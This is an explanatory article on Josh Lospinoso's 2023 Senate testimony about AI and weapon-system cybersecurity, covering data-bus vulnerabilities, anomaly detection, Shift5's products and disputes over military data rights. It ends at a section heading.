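# Josh Lospinoso on AI in defense cybersecurity and the 2023 Senate testimony

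## Lospinoso's career and the April 2023 hearing

Josh Lospinoso is an American software entrepreneur and former Army officer who works on the security of the computers inside military vehicles and aircraft. In 2018 he founded Shift5 with James Correnti and Michael Weigand, and he ran it until January 2026. The company, in Arlington, Virginia, collects and monitors data from those computers. On April 19, 2023, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee about artificial intelligence (AI) in the Department of Defense (DoD). He said that most major American weapon systems are not ready for AI, and that the department cannot protect those systems from cyberattack without AI.

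Both claims concern military machinery. In defense usage, a weapon system is a whole platform, such as an aircraft, ship or combat vehicle, including its computers and software. When the pilot of a modern fighter jet moves the stick, a sensor measures the movement, a flight-control computer calculates how far each control surface should turn, and actuators turn the surfaces. Other computers manage the engine, radar and radios. These are all operational technology (OT), meaning computers that run or monitor physical machinery. An office's email servers and laptops are information technology (IT).

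The jet's computers use one another's results. For example, the pilot's display and the autopilot both use the speed and altitude that the navigation unit calculates. A separate wire between every pair of computers would be heavy and hard to maintain, so designers connect them to a data bus, which is shared wiring with an agreed message format. A recorder attached to the bus can capture much of what the aircraft is doing from moment to moment. An attacker who puts false messages on the bus may be able to mislead the computers that read them. Much of the testimony follows from these two possibilities.

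### From West Point to Cyber Command

Lospinoso comes from Sparta, New Jersey. According to *Josh Lospinoso*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the attacks of September 11, 2001 prompted him to enlist at seventeen, after a year of training with the National Guard. He then majored in economics and operations research at the US Military Academy at West Point. The Rhodes Trust (2008), which awarded him a scholarship to Oxford in his final year, noted his research on social networks and his top-secret work on intercepted signals at the National Security Agency (NSA).

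He graduated in 2009. According to West Point's announcement of the scholarship, he was to earn a master's degree in applied statistics and then serve as an infantry officer. The master's became a three-year doctorate in statistics, during which he deployed to Baghdad in the fall of 2010 to join a center that analyzed roadside bombs. He built a prototype program for the center to plan convoy routes. According to West Point's *1LT Josh Lospinoso*, he fitted a statistical model to past bomb attacks, using predictors that included patrol reports and GPS traffic data, and the program estimated the risk along each route. While at Oxford, he co-founded RedOwl Analytics, a security software company whose product looked for threats from an organization's insiders. Raytheon's Forcepoint business bought the company in 2017.

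Biographies disagree about how long Lospinoso served. AUSA's *March 2021 Community Partner Spotlight* (2021), from the Association of the United States Army, credits him with ten years as a cyber officer who led teams building hacking tools for the NSA, Army Cyber Command and the Cyber National Mission Force. DefenseScoop's *Josh Lospinoso*, a trade-press profile, gives more than a dozen years "as a captain and cyber officer". The best evidence is the author's note to an essay he published in July 2018. According to the note, he graduated in 2009, completed the infantry officers' course and Ranger School after Oxford, and transferred into the Army's new Cyber Branch in 2014. He was still a captain on active duty when the essay appeared, but was resigning. He had therefore been a commissioned officer for about nine years, three of them largely at Oxford, and had spent roughly four in the Cyber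 Branch. AUSA's ten years is a fair rounding of his whole time as an officer. DefenseScoop's figure probably counts from his enlistment as a teenager, including his years as a cadet.

In *Fish Out of Water*, an essay on the national security site War on the Rocks, Lospinoso (2018) argued that the armed forces drive out the people that Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations in computer networks, depends on most. He meant operators, who break into computers or hunt for intruders on friendly ones, and tool developers, who write the software that operators use. He wrote that no school reliably produces either, because the skill comes from years of practice and real missions.

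His complaint was about incentives. The law on officers' careers ties promotion mainly to time served, and only about 3 percent of officers move up early. A military hacker also answers to two commanders, one who directs the missions and another who checks fitness tests and mandatory training. The second writes the evaluations that promotion boards read, so an ambitious hacker has to spend a year or two in an administrative post, away from technical work. Retention bonuses came to a few hundred dollars a month. Meanwhile, the government was paying contractors several times a developer's annual salary for tools much like those a good developer in uniform made every quarter.

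He proposed a remedy modeled on military medicine. The services could pay for graduate school in return for six years' service, promote hackers on a schedule like that of physicians, and otherwise leave them to their work. He also wanted early promotion for the best junior officers and senior commissions for experts from industry. His evidence is mostly his own experience. Lospinoso conceded that the services were reporting satisfactory retention to Congress, but he countered with the departures he had seen, without giving a number. He was among those who left, according to the note, to work on a book and another company. The book, *C++ Crash Course*, an introduction to the programming language, came out in 2019.

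The company was Shift5, and its focus also came from Army work. The fiscal year 2016 defense law had ordered the DoD to assess individual weapon systems for cyber vulnerabilities. In his written statement, *Testimony by Dr. Josh Lospinoso To the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Lospinoso recalled that he and his colleagues had spent considerable time studying such systems and that the results "unsettled us deeply". He wrote that a cell phone looked like a fortress compared with a weapon system.

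Lospinoso no longer runs Shift5. On January 26, 2026, Shift5 (2026) named Toby Magsig, a retired Army commander from the defense contractor L3Harris, as president and interim chief executive. Lospinoso gave up daily management but stayed on as founder and board member to work on long-term vision, major products and "key strategic engagements". Bruno put it more bluntly in *Shift5 Founding CEO Steps Aside*, writing that the company had replaced its co-founding chief "immediately". On June 23, Shift5 (2026) made Magsig's appointment permanent and filled several other executive posts. That announcement does not mention Lospinoso, whose latest role on record is his board seat.

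### The hearing

Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity in 2023, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota was its senior Republican. Manchin opened the session by asking which private-sector developments in AI could benefit the DoD. He also wanted to hear about bias and ethics, and above all about data, which he called the department's "most crucial resource" in developing AI. Rounds was more interested in AI as a tool of cyber defense and as a new target for attackers. ChatGPT had been released less than five months earlier, and a public letter had just called for a pause in AI development, so the questions ranged well beyond weapons.

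The hearing drew on the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the defense law for 2019. Lospinoso built his statement around the commission's final report, which was published in 2021 and ran to more than 750 pages. He summarized it as saying that AI will exceed people at a wide range of tasks, with world-altering effects, and that AI in the hands of rivals, especially China, will challenge American technological dominance. In his spoken remarks, he said the report warned that China would pass the United States within a decade if trends continued. He discussed three of its recommendations, which were to manage the risks of AI-enabled weapons, establish justified confidence in AI systems, and offer a democratic model of their use. He argued that all three first require good data. Manchin said Congress had by then enacted many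 of the commission's proposals, though not all.

Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, testified alongside Lospinoso. He had served in the White House and was now president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the government. Matheny was concerned about the most powerful commercial models. He asked for tight controls on advanced chips, mandatory reports to the government on large training runs, and contract terms requiring AI developers to guard their models against theft. The third witness, Shyam Sankar, was chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the military. Sankar wanted the DoD to give soldiers AI early and improve it through use. He complained that no leading language model could yet run on the department's secret networks.

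Manchin had also hoped to question Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, about how it manages that data, but its witnesses could not attend because of scheduling conflicts. Two of the three people who did speak were executives of firms selling data software to the department they were advising. In his statement, on Shift5 letterhead, Lospinoso urged Congress to pay for "readily available technology solutions" in place of further study. His obvious commercial interest is a reason to look for outside evidence, especially on whether the products he had in mind work as well as he said, though it does not make him wrong about the weapons.

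His testimony comes in three forms, of which the six-page written statement is the most careful. It presents his two headline claims as numbered facts: "Most major weapon systems are not AI ready" and "We cannot solve weapon system cybersecurity without AI". The first claim is about data and does not address whether a weapon could or should act on its own. Lospinoso explained that the DoD lacks the ability to collect, translate, enrich, store and process data from its weapon systems, and that without this ability, no AI application for security, maintenance or operations can use that data. To support the second claim, he wrote that these systems have almost no protection beyond their obscurity, and that the practical way to defend them is to use software to detect abnormal traffic on their data networks. He also recommended ordinary measures such as access controls and software patching.

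In his opening remarks, which lasted a few minutes, Lospinoso repeated the two claims in starker terms. He told the senators that without AI the DoD "will never be able to keep these weapon systems cyber secured", and he left out the ordinary measures. He also widened the first claim, saying that the weapons were "incapable of hosting" AI and needed onboard computers that could process data on the spot. In his written statement he had said that certified hardware of this kind was already on the market. The two claims are consistent if the problem was that few programs had bought and installed it.

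In the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lospinoso's answers to questions take up more room than his prepared remarks. They cover attacks on AI models, the proposed pause, autonomous weapons, China and jobs, most of which his written statement hardly touches. He was also more specific about who was at fault. The written statement refers to "contractual obligations" that in some cases stop the department from extracting data, but he told Senator Gary Peters of Michigan that the large defense contractors "lock that data up" in order to sell further products. He also made a concession to Peters that is in neither prepared text, saying that new weapon systems were making great progress on security and that the worst difficulty lay with older ones, whose managers had neither the money nor the formal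 requirements to fix them.

### The request for recommendations

After the first round of answers, Manchin asked the witnesses to "put a little team together" and, within 30 to 60 days, send the subcommittee their thoughts on what it should do, so that it could start work on legislation. He thought Congress had made many mistakes with the internet by setting rules too late. He repeated the request before he left the room. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported the request the same day.

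No joint paper from the three witnesses has been found, so what they sent, if anything, is unknown. Legislation followed on October 3, 2023, when Manchin and Rounds introduced a short bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3004* (2023), with two main provisions. One gave the DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer authority to access and control all data that any part of the department collects, acquires or uses. The other created a council under that officer to oversee AI policy. The bill never left committee, but nearly the same text became Section 1521 of the annual defense act that passed in December. In *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*, the law firm Akin Gump traced the section to the House and Senate versions of that act, which had passed their chambers in the summer.

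The witnesses could have had some influence on the bill, since a 60-day deadline would have fallen in mid-June, but the evidence that they did is thin. The bill's text contains no reference to the hearing, and Manchin had stated the central idea before any witness spoke. He said in his opening remarks that the Pentagon owns the data its missions collect and should be able to use it across all its systems. Lospinoso had asked Congress to go further and create a funded requirement that every major weapon system collect its data and pass it on. The bill contains no such requirement, so its authority over data the department has already collected is of little help where data goes unrecorded.

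A modest version of the guardrails Manchin had talked about came a year later. According to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225*, an entry in ETO AGORA's archive of AI laws, Congress also made the same council responsible for assessing AI models for national security risks and planning how to keep adversaries from accessing them. These duties are closer to what Matheny had asked for than to anything in Lospinoso's statement.

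## Securing the computers inside weapon systems

Lospinoso's argument that the DoD cannot secure its weapons without AI starts with how engineers built them. In his written statement, he said that each major weapon system contains dozens, sometimes hundreds, of special-purpose computers. The designers of some older systems assumed that a weapon would stay cut off from other networks after it left the assembly line, so they saw little need for its components to check where messages came from. Lospinoso called the results "complete trust systems". Modern office networks aim for the opposite, "zero trust", in which a computer trusts no request until it has verified the sender.

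Weapon systems are no longer isolated. Many now have radio links to satellites and other weapons, and almost all connect to laptops for routine maintenance. An attacker who gets malicious software onto one of these laptops may reach an aircraft that never connects to the internet. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress, includes a civilian example of an attacker using one connected component to reach others. In 2015, researchers remotely broke into an internet-connected component of a Jeep Cherokee and used it to reach the car's data bus, which let them shut off the engine and control the brakes.

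New electronics with built-in security would remove much of the danger, but Lospinoso ruled them out for existing weapons because of "long timelines and astounding costs". GAO's evidence supports him, since it shows that even much smaller changes can be slow. Officials in one program told the auditors that they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed weapons can receive patches only when they return to particular locations. In SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, an Associated Press interview soon after the hearing, Lospinoso said building a new platform is sometimes easier than redesigning the digital parts of an old one.

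His alternative is to monitor the bus for signs of an intrusion, which leaves the old components in place. Observability is the ability to see what a digital system is doing by recording and reading its data. Lospinoso called it the first step in securing a weapon, partly because it helps engineers design the other defenses. He concluded that the software searching for intrusions has to be AI, but he gave much less support for this than for the earlier steps in his argument.

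### How a forged message gets through

Many American military aircraft use a data bus that follows MIL-STD-1553, a standard from 1973. One computer, the bus controller, directs all the traffic by sending commands to numbered components, which reply. For example, it might tell the navigation unit to report the altitude. Up to 31 components share the wire, which carries one million bits per second. Each receiver checks that a message has the right form and length, and an extra bit in every word helps it catch electrical errors. The format has no field for authenticating the sender. Its designers were guarding against noise and failed parts, and malicious software was hardly a concern in 1973.

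An attacker who has taken over the software of one component on the bus could make it send a command in the controller's format, or put a false altitude on the wire in place of the navigation unit's reply. The pilot's display would then receive a well-formed message and show the wrong altitude, and the autopilot might act on it.

To do this, the attacker needs to know which number belongs to which component, how each message encodes its values, and when the other components expect it. These details differ between aircraft and are mostly not public. Lospinoso described this obscurity as nearly the only protection weapons have, and it does make attacks harder.

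The jump in AI models' hacking ability in 2026 has probably made unfamiliar components less of an obstacle to attackers. Working out what such a component will accept used to take a scarce specialist a long time, and a capable model can shorten that work for anyone who obtains the component's software. At the 2023 hearing, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, Matheny asked the DoD's security testers to track this kind of development, including the automated creation of cyber weapons. An attacker with such a model still needs a path onto the bus. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but this helps less when a weapon takes months or years to patch.

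### Detection as a classification problem

In his written statement, Lospinoso described stopping intrusions as a "classification problem". Software has to sort the malicious messages it receives from the normal ones. One common method, anomaly detection, flags departures from a pattern of normal behavior that is either learned from recordings or written by an engineer. The method suits weapons because it does not need to learn from a large collection of past attacks. Lospinoso told the senators that several algorithms are "very good at detecting many kinds of cyberattacks against weapon systems". He did not name the algorithms or say how often they are wrong.

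The detector's error rate matters a great deal because a bus carries so many harmless messages. For example, a bus carrying 1,000 messages a second, a plausible load for MIL-STD-1553, carries 3.6 million an hour. A detector that wrongly flags only one harmless message in 100,000 would raise about 36 false alarms in that hour. If an attack during the same hour sends 10 messages and the detector catches every one, the crew gets about 46 alarms, of which about 22 percent are real.

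Even that overstates the detector's performance, since most hours contain no attack. With one such attack in every 1,000 hours of flight, the crew would get about 36,000 false alarms for 10 real ones, and would almost certainly stop paying attention long before the attack came. GAO's auditors found a case of this in DoD test reports. One weapon's intrusion detection software correctly identified the testers' activity, but its warning indicator was always red, and the operators had learned to ignore it.

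Engineers can do much better by looking at groups of messages. In the example, they could sound the alarm only when the detector flags at least three messages within the same second. If false alarms were scattered at random, three would coincide about once in 1,700 hours, while an attack that sent its 10 messages in a burst would still set off the alarm. In practice, false alarms are probably less scattered, because a failing sensor or an unusual maneuver can produce a long run of strange messages. A patient attacker can also space out the forged ones. Lospinoso recognized part of this difficulty. Telling a maintenance problem from a cyberattack is harder than spotting something unusual, and he wrote that the DoD would need models able to do it.

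### Whether the detector has to be AI

No person can read 3.6 million messages an hour, so monitoring a bus requires software, but simple software could do much of it. The controller on a MIL-STD-1553 bus normally follows a schedule that engineers set in advance, so the traffic is much more regular than an office network's. An engineer with the design documents can write fixed rules for which component sends each message, how often, and what values are possible. Without a trained model, software can use these rules to catch a forged message that arrives at the wrong time or reports an impossible altitude.

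The case for AI is stronger when a forged message is well timed and plausible. A false altitude may be physically possible but inconsistent with the engine power, airspeed and pitch that other components report. A model trained on thousands of flights might detect a mismatch that a short list of rules would miss, although engineers can also write some of these relationships as equations. A learned model can also help when the government lacks the contractor's documents and has to infer the normal pattern from the traffic itself. However, attackers can try to deceive the model.

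Two other defenses can stop an attack before any alarm sounds. One is authentication, in which each message carries a cryptographic code that only a component with the right key could have produced. This would defeat many simple forgeries, but it is hard to add to old buses. The longest MIL-STD-1553 message holds 512 bits of data, so a 64-bit code would take up an eighth of it, and the components at both ends would need new software and keys. Authentication also would not stop an attacker who controls a component with a valid key. Adding it to an old fleet comes close to the redesign that Lospinoso considered unaffordable, but requiring it on a new aircraft is much more reasonable.

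Segmentation is easier to add later. Engineers divide the network, for example separating the radios from the flight controls, and connect the parts through a gateway that passes only messages on an approved list. In a car like the Jeep, such a gateway could keep an intruder in the entertainment system away from the brakes. It does nothing against an attacker who enters on the protected side, perhaps through a maintenance laptop, so monitoring is valuable there.

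After an intrusion is detected, the crew still has to decide what to do. An office can often disconnect or restart a suspicious computer, but GAO pointed out that this is a problem in an aircraft. Software that automatically blocked suspicious messages would sometimes block legitimate ones, and at 36 false alarms an hour this could be more dangerous than the rare attack. Lospinoso used the term "intrusion prevention", but the classification he described only identifies the intrusion.

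A weaker version of what Lospinoso told the senators is therefore sound. Automated monitoring is probably the fastest way to add some protection to a weapon whose electronics nobody will replace soon, and AI may improve that monitoring. To show that the DoD can "never" secure these systems without AI, Lospinoso would have needed evidence that rules, gateways and ordinary precautions fail where AI succeeds, and he offered none. In his written statement, he recommends several of those precautions and says that each reinforces the others.

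### What the auditors found

Section 1647 of the fiscal year 2016 defense act ordered the vulnerability assessments that Lospinoso recalled and gave the DoD until the end of 2019 to assess every weapon system. It also required strategies for reducing the risks. The department combined existing test results with some new tests and concentrated on weapons already in service, some of which had never had a cybersecurity test.

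GAO's 2018 audit, which Lospinoso cited in both his written and spoken testimony, focused instead on weapons still in development. The auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests that DoD teams ran on selected systems between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine major programs. They found that nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could stop the weapon from doing its job.

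The testers rarely needed advanced methods. A team of two gained access to one weapon in an hour and full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A DoD test official cautioned that such times are a poor measure of security, since a determined enemy could spend months trying. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which testers looked up on the internet. One system restricted ordinary users' access but did not encrypt its internal messages, so any user could read an administrator's password off the network. Another program had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier test.

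Operators often failed to notice the intrusions. One test team worked for several weeks without detection, and another went undetected while being deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In several tests, the system's logs recorded the intrusion but nobody read them.

These results strongly support Lospinoso's warning about the weapons but only partly support his remedy. Better monitoring would have helped the operators who saw no sign of the break-ins. However, many of the break-ins resulted from problems with passwords and encryption or from unfixed flaws, all of which have well-known remedies that do not involve AI. Where logs and alarms already existed, people did not check them or had stopped believing them. The audit is also weak evidence about data buses, because the tests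 generally did not target industrial control systems or devices that cannot connect to the internet. The testers had limited time, in one case just 41 hours, and mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. GAO concluded that the vulnerabilities the DoD knew about were probably a fraction of the total. On the other hand, the weapons were unfinished, and their makers may have fixed some of the flaws before delivery.

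Lospinoso told the senators in 2023 that the country had made "disconcertingly little progress" on the problems in that audit. GAO's follow-up, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), gives a more mixed picture. It reported that programs had better access to experts and more guidance, and that the ones it examined had done or planned more testing during development than earlier programs had. But three of the five programs GAO examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements, and a contractor has to deliver only what its contract specifies. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps tell their programs how to write such requirements, as the Air Force already did. The Army issued its guidance in 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs, and to have the Marine Corps covered, by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the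 recommendation.

The latest evidence is worse for new weapons, which Lospinoso had praised for "great progress". GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programs completed key cybersecurity assessments on time than a year earlier. Of 19 programs on a faster track, meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years, only four had done the recommended assessments or planned to do them before moving to another track, compared with three of 12 the year before. In its project to replace the B-52 bomber's engines, the Air Force plans to run two key cybersecurity tests after production begins, when flaws are harder to fix. More programs are applying zero-trust principles, but most have no zero-trust strategy, and the DoD has yet to write its zero-trust guidance for weapon systems.

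The office that oversees such testing for the Secretary of Defense has also shrunk. GAO noted in another review that a May 2025 memorandum directed the office to cut staff and eliminate any functions that the law does not require.

Lospinoso was too harsh about the period up to 2021, when testing and guidance improved, and too optimistic about new weapons. His complaint about older weapons is harder to check. GAO's follow-ups mostly cover weapons that the DoD is still developing or buying, and their measures are tests, plans and contract terms, which don't directly show whether an old aircraft is harder to break into now than in 2018.

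### What Shift5 sells

The remedy Lospinoso described to Congress closely resembles the product of his own company, Shift5. He said certified hardware was already on the market, with software that captures all the traffic "from every bus". In a release about an Air Force contract, Shift5 described its business as a subscription service that gives operators access to data from onboard operational technology and analyzes it on the vehicle. Boeing, a Shift5 partner, describes the same arrangement in *Near-real-time data powers faster fault and threat detection* (2026). Shift5's hardware records the data, which Boeing's software can then use to predict maintenance needs and Shift5's software can use to detect intrusions. The two companies chose the C-17 transport plane as the first aircraft on which to explore uses for the data.

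Shift5 also works on anomaly detection for the Army's HIMARS rocket launcher, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Shift5 Books Army Contract for HIMARS Security & Maintenance*. It has a contract for F-16 upgrade prototypes, which it valued at up to $9.9 million and expects to complete in 2027. The Navy hired the company to test maintenance predictions on the Marine Corps's V-22 Osprey. That job includes writing "detection rules", according to Defense and Munitions, so even Shift5's work does not depend entirely on AI. Its civilian customers have included rail operators and the airline JetBlue.

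Lospinoso's best evidence that such equipment works at scale was that the military had completed its "first full-fleet deployment" in 2022 and had already shared many terabytes of data from it. He did not name the fleet or the supplier. If his account is accurate, the services can install recorders across a whole fleet and retrieve the data. But that does not show how many attacks the software would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

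The funded requirement Lospinoso asked Congress for would have created a large market for Shift5, which was still a small supplier nearly three years later. In January 2026, Washington Technology's *Shift5 hires former L3Harris exec as interim CEO* reported that the company's unclassified revenue as a prime contractor was about $11.3 million over the previous 12 months. The Air Force accounted for 91 percent of it and Special Operations Command for the rest. The figure excludes classified work, subcontracts and commercial customers. Investors expected far more, having put $75 million into the company in September 2025. They included the venture capital arm of Booz Allen, a large government contractor.

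The sum in the title of Shift5's *$950 Million Contract Brings OT Cybersecurity Innovation to DoD Weapon Systems* (2022) is a ceiling on orders that several companies could compete for. In October 2026, Shift5 announced a more substantial award, a five-year, $99 million contract for Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new system for directing its forces. That is nearly $20 million a year if spread evenly. In February, Shift5 (2026) had described its part in the project as collecting and translating data on the condition of vehicles for commanders and logistics staff. The Army's largest known purchase from the company therefore seems to be more for collecting vehicle data than for detecting intruders.

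## Who can collect and use the data that weapons produce

Access to vehicle data was also central to Lospinoso's requests to Congress. He based his claim that most major weapon systems are not AI-ready mainly on the failure to record their data. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, he told Senator Peters that the vast majority of this data "evaporates into the ether", in addition to the data that large contractors lock up. He recalled that when he was an Army officer, it drove him "absolutely crazy" that the military could operate an aircraft or a submarine in combat but could not collect or own its data.

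Lospinoso gave no figures for either problem. He said in his written statement that in 2018 no weapon system collected anywhere near all of its data. His claim is about completeness, since many military aircraft do record selected readings for accident investigators and engine mechanics. Sankar, the witness from Palantir, partly agreed. He said that American forces collect more data than others but also throw away an enormous amount, often because older software could not use it to make any decision.

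Recording a weapon's data is the first of several steps in preparing it to train a model. Suppose the Air Force wants a model that predicts when fuel pumps will fail. A recorder on the data bus has to copy the pump's messages during each flight. After landing, the ground crew has to move the recording to cloud storage, which is hard when a fleet produces terabytes. Software then translates the messages into a common format and adds context, such as the aircraft's serial number and the weather. Someone also has to label the recording so that the model has failures to learn from, for example by linking it to a mechanic's note that the pump failed two days later. Finally, the squadron has to share the result with whoever is building the model.

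Lospinoso wrote that data scientists spend 90 percent of their time on work like this. The figure is a common rule of thumb, and he cited no study for it. Matheny had seen the same pattern in Project Maven, a DoD effort to use AI to find objects in drone video. He told the senators that the hard part was the "elbow grease" of cleaning data and getting networks to exchange it, not the algorithm.

Lospinoso asked Congress for a funded requirement that covers most of these steps. It would directly address the problem of unrecorded data, but it would help less with data that a contractor controls, because the government may need documents or permissions it never bought.

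### Recordings, decoding documents and designs

The testimony uses "data" for three different things without distinguishing them. The first is the recordings a weapon produces in use, such as its altitude and fuel pressure. The second is the interface document, which lists what each number on the weapon's data bus means and which an analyst needs to read the recordings. The third is design data, such as drawings, manufacturing instructions and source code, which someone needs to build or change the parts. The government can have any one of these without the others.

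For example, suppose a recorder captures the value 0x1F40, which is 8,000 written in base 16. If the interface document defines the value as an altitude in feet, the aircraft was at 8,000 feet. If the document defines it as a pressure in hundredths of a pound per square inch, the pressure was 80 pounds per square inch. The value could also be an altitude in steps of four feet, which would put the aircraft at 32,000 feet, or the settings of 16 on-off switches, with six of them on. The recording is accurate in every case, but nobody can tell which reading is right without the document.

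Analysts can sometimes work out what a value means. If it climbs after takeoff, levels off and matches the height on a GPS track, it is probably an altitude. Values that rarely change, such as a fault code that appears only when a pump is failing, are much harder to identify. Maintenance models depend on those values. A software update can also rearrange the messages.

The analyst does not need the product's design to interpret the data. An analyst can know that a value is an altitude in feet without knowing how the navigation unit calculated it. A contractor could therefore hand over the interface document and usually reveal little about how to build its product.

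Data rights are the government's legal and contractual rights to use and share a contractor's technical data and software. They depend mostly on who paid for the development. The main classes are:

| Class | Where it usually applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Work that the government paid for entirely, plus most data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training | Use and share it for any purpose |
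| Government purpose rights | Work with both government and private funding | Use it and give it to other contractors for government work, but not for commercial use; the rights normally become unlimited after five years |
| Limited rights | Technical data on privately funded products | Use it internally, but not for manufacturing; share it outside only in narrow cases, such as emergency repairs |
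| Restricted rights | Privately funded noncommercial software | Run it on one computer at a time, with narrow exceptions for sharing |
| Specifically negotiated rights | Whatever the two sides agree to cover | Whatever the license allows |

If a program's contract never ordered the interface document, the contractor may not have delivered a copy, regardless of what rights the government would have had to it.

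Congress designed these classes for information that contractors create, and recordings fit them poorly. When an Air Force crew flies an Air Force jet, the government has a strong case for owning the recording, and Manchin assumed as much in his opening remarks. But a contract can leave the contractor in control of the recorder, the file format or the download tool. Lospinoso's complaint about "contractual obligations" probably refers to terms like these, although he did not cite a contract.

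### What GAO found in five programs

The best evidence about the contractors' role is GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), an audit conducted between March 2024 and September 2025. It covers five weapons in service: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker combat vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. GAO read the programs' plans and contracts and interviewed officials and maintenance staff. It chose programs with known data-rights problems, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often. A DoD survey of more than 200 programs, which GAO cites, is better evidence of how common the problems are. Half of the programs that responded had gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or in-house repair, and nearly half considered the price of filling them unreasonable.

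All five programs depended on the original manufacturer or main contractor for some maintenance because they lacked data or the right to use it. F-35 mechanics needed contractors' help to repair significant corrosion. On a Littoral Combat Ship, a repair firm would not replace a crane's hydraulic motor without the manufacturer present. Arranging the visit took two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick. The F/A-18 program has tried for over a decade to buy the rights to certain radio-frequency cables, and its mechanics now take the cables from grounded jets. The Army failed to get unlimited rights to the basic Stryker vehicle. In 2024, it gave the main contractor a noncompetitive technical support contract worth about $534 million over five years.

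The DoD shares the blame because in the past it often chose to leave maintenance to contractors and therefore bought little technical data. The F-35 program released its intellectual property strategy in July 2025, 11 years after GAO reported that the program had none.

Programs also struggle to check the data they do receive. One Stryker contract produced at least 1,274 items. The F/A-18 program checks a sample of each delivery and rejects 80 percent of deliveries because the contractor marked documents with improper restrictions. Sometimes the government already has the rights it needs. The F-15 program learned from an Air Force tool that searches old contracts that it had full rights to a problematic part. By February 2025, only the team that built the tool could still use it, and funding was short.

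GAO's findings support Lospinoso's complaint that contractors control information the military needs, though the auditors did not investigate contractors' motives. In the example closest to the problem he described, F-35 officials said the technical data they receive is often out of date, so they pay for access to the contractor's own systems. However, the review covers manuals, drawings and the rights to them, not how much data weapons record in use, so the larger part of his claim rests on his and Sankar's testimony.

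### The fight over a right to repair

Congress has treated data rights mainly as a repair issue. In 2025, lawmakers from both parties backed a proposal to make contractors provide the technical data troops need to fix their own equipment. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reported that defense contractors killed it in the final negotiations over the 2026 defense act. President Trump signed the act without it on December 18, 2025, according to Wilson's *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

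The replacement was much weaker. The law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *Defense Funding and Policies Set for Next Year* (2025) that Section 805 of the act instead requires a digital tracking system, and requires the DoD to identify where it lacks technical data and negotiate with contractors for it. Another law firm, Crowell, warned in *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* that the DoD may now ask to buy government purpose rights even for commercial products.

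The DoD has also acted on its own. In a memorandum of April 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to put right-to-repair terms in new contracts and seek them in existing ones. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, he told the military services to keep catalogs of their data. He also let the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer direct the release of that data to cleared users with a valid purpose, which strengthened the authority Congress had given the office in 2023. These orders help with information that somebody has already recorded.

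The House and Senate bills for the 2027 defense act go further and would make government purpose rights the default for the technical data and software that contractors deliver. To keep more control, a contractor would have to prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains that the Senate's default applies only to noncommercial products and services, while the House's is broader.

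The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026), but a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed 50 to 46. In early October, the two chambers were still reconciling their texts. Negotiators could drop the default, as they dropped the repair proposal a year earlier.

Even if it becomes law, the default on rights would solve only part of the AI problem. It would let the DoD give an interface document to another company for government work. But it applies to what contractors deliver, so a program that never ordered the document would still lack it. The default also would not make any weapon record more of its data.

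Industry's main objection is that companies will invest less. In the *Multi Association Letter on FY27 NDAA IP Provisions* (2026), the Aerospace Industries Association and 14 other groups pointed out that government purpose rights would let the DoD share privately funded technology to make competitive purchases and develop new products. A company worried about this might refuse defense work or offer an older version of its product. The risk is greatest for a startup that depends on a single invention. The groups also argued that the default goes beyond what repairs require, since the military already has unlimited rights to service manuals, troubleshooting guides and parts lists.

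GAO's evidence partly contradicts this last point. The DoD's intellectual property specialists told GAO that maintenance fairly often requires detailed manufacturing data, which the law excludes from the government's unlimited rights. Programs and contractors then argue over what the government may ask for, and GAO recommended that Congress clarify the rule.

Waiting for contractors also delays repairs. General Bradford Gering, the Marine Corps's second-ranking officer, told senators about a control panel in an amphibious vehicle, Roll Call reported. The repair takes about eight months through a contractor. With access to an original part, it would take less than a month, and a trained Marine could do the work in about four hours. Some scholars think the provisions would protect patents and trade secrets, according to Robertson (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex.

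The investment argument is still serious for designs. Government purpose rights do not allow commercial use, but that restriction does little to protect a company whose only customer is the military. The argument is much weaker for recordings and interface documents. A competitor cannot build a navigation unit from a list of its messages, although some recordings, such as a radar's internal signals, could reveal more. The contractor would mainly lose its position as the only seller of analysis of the data, and Shift5 would be among the companies to gain. Congress could require contractors to deliver the recordings and the documents needed to read them while leaving the rights to designs as they are.

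### Whether good data has to come first

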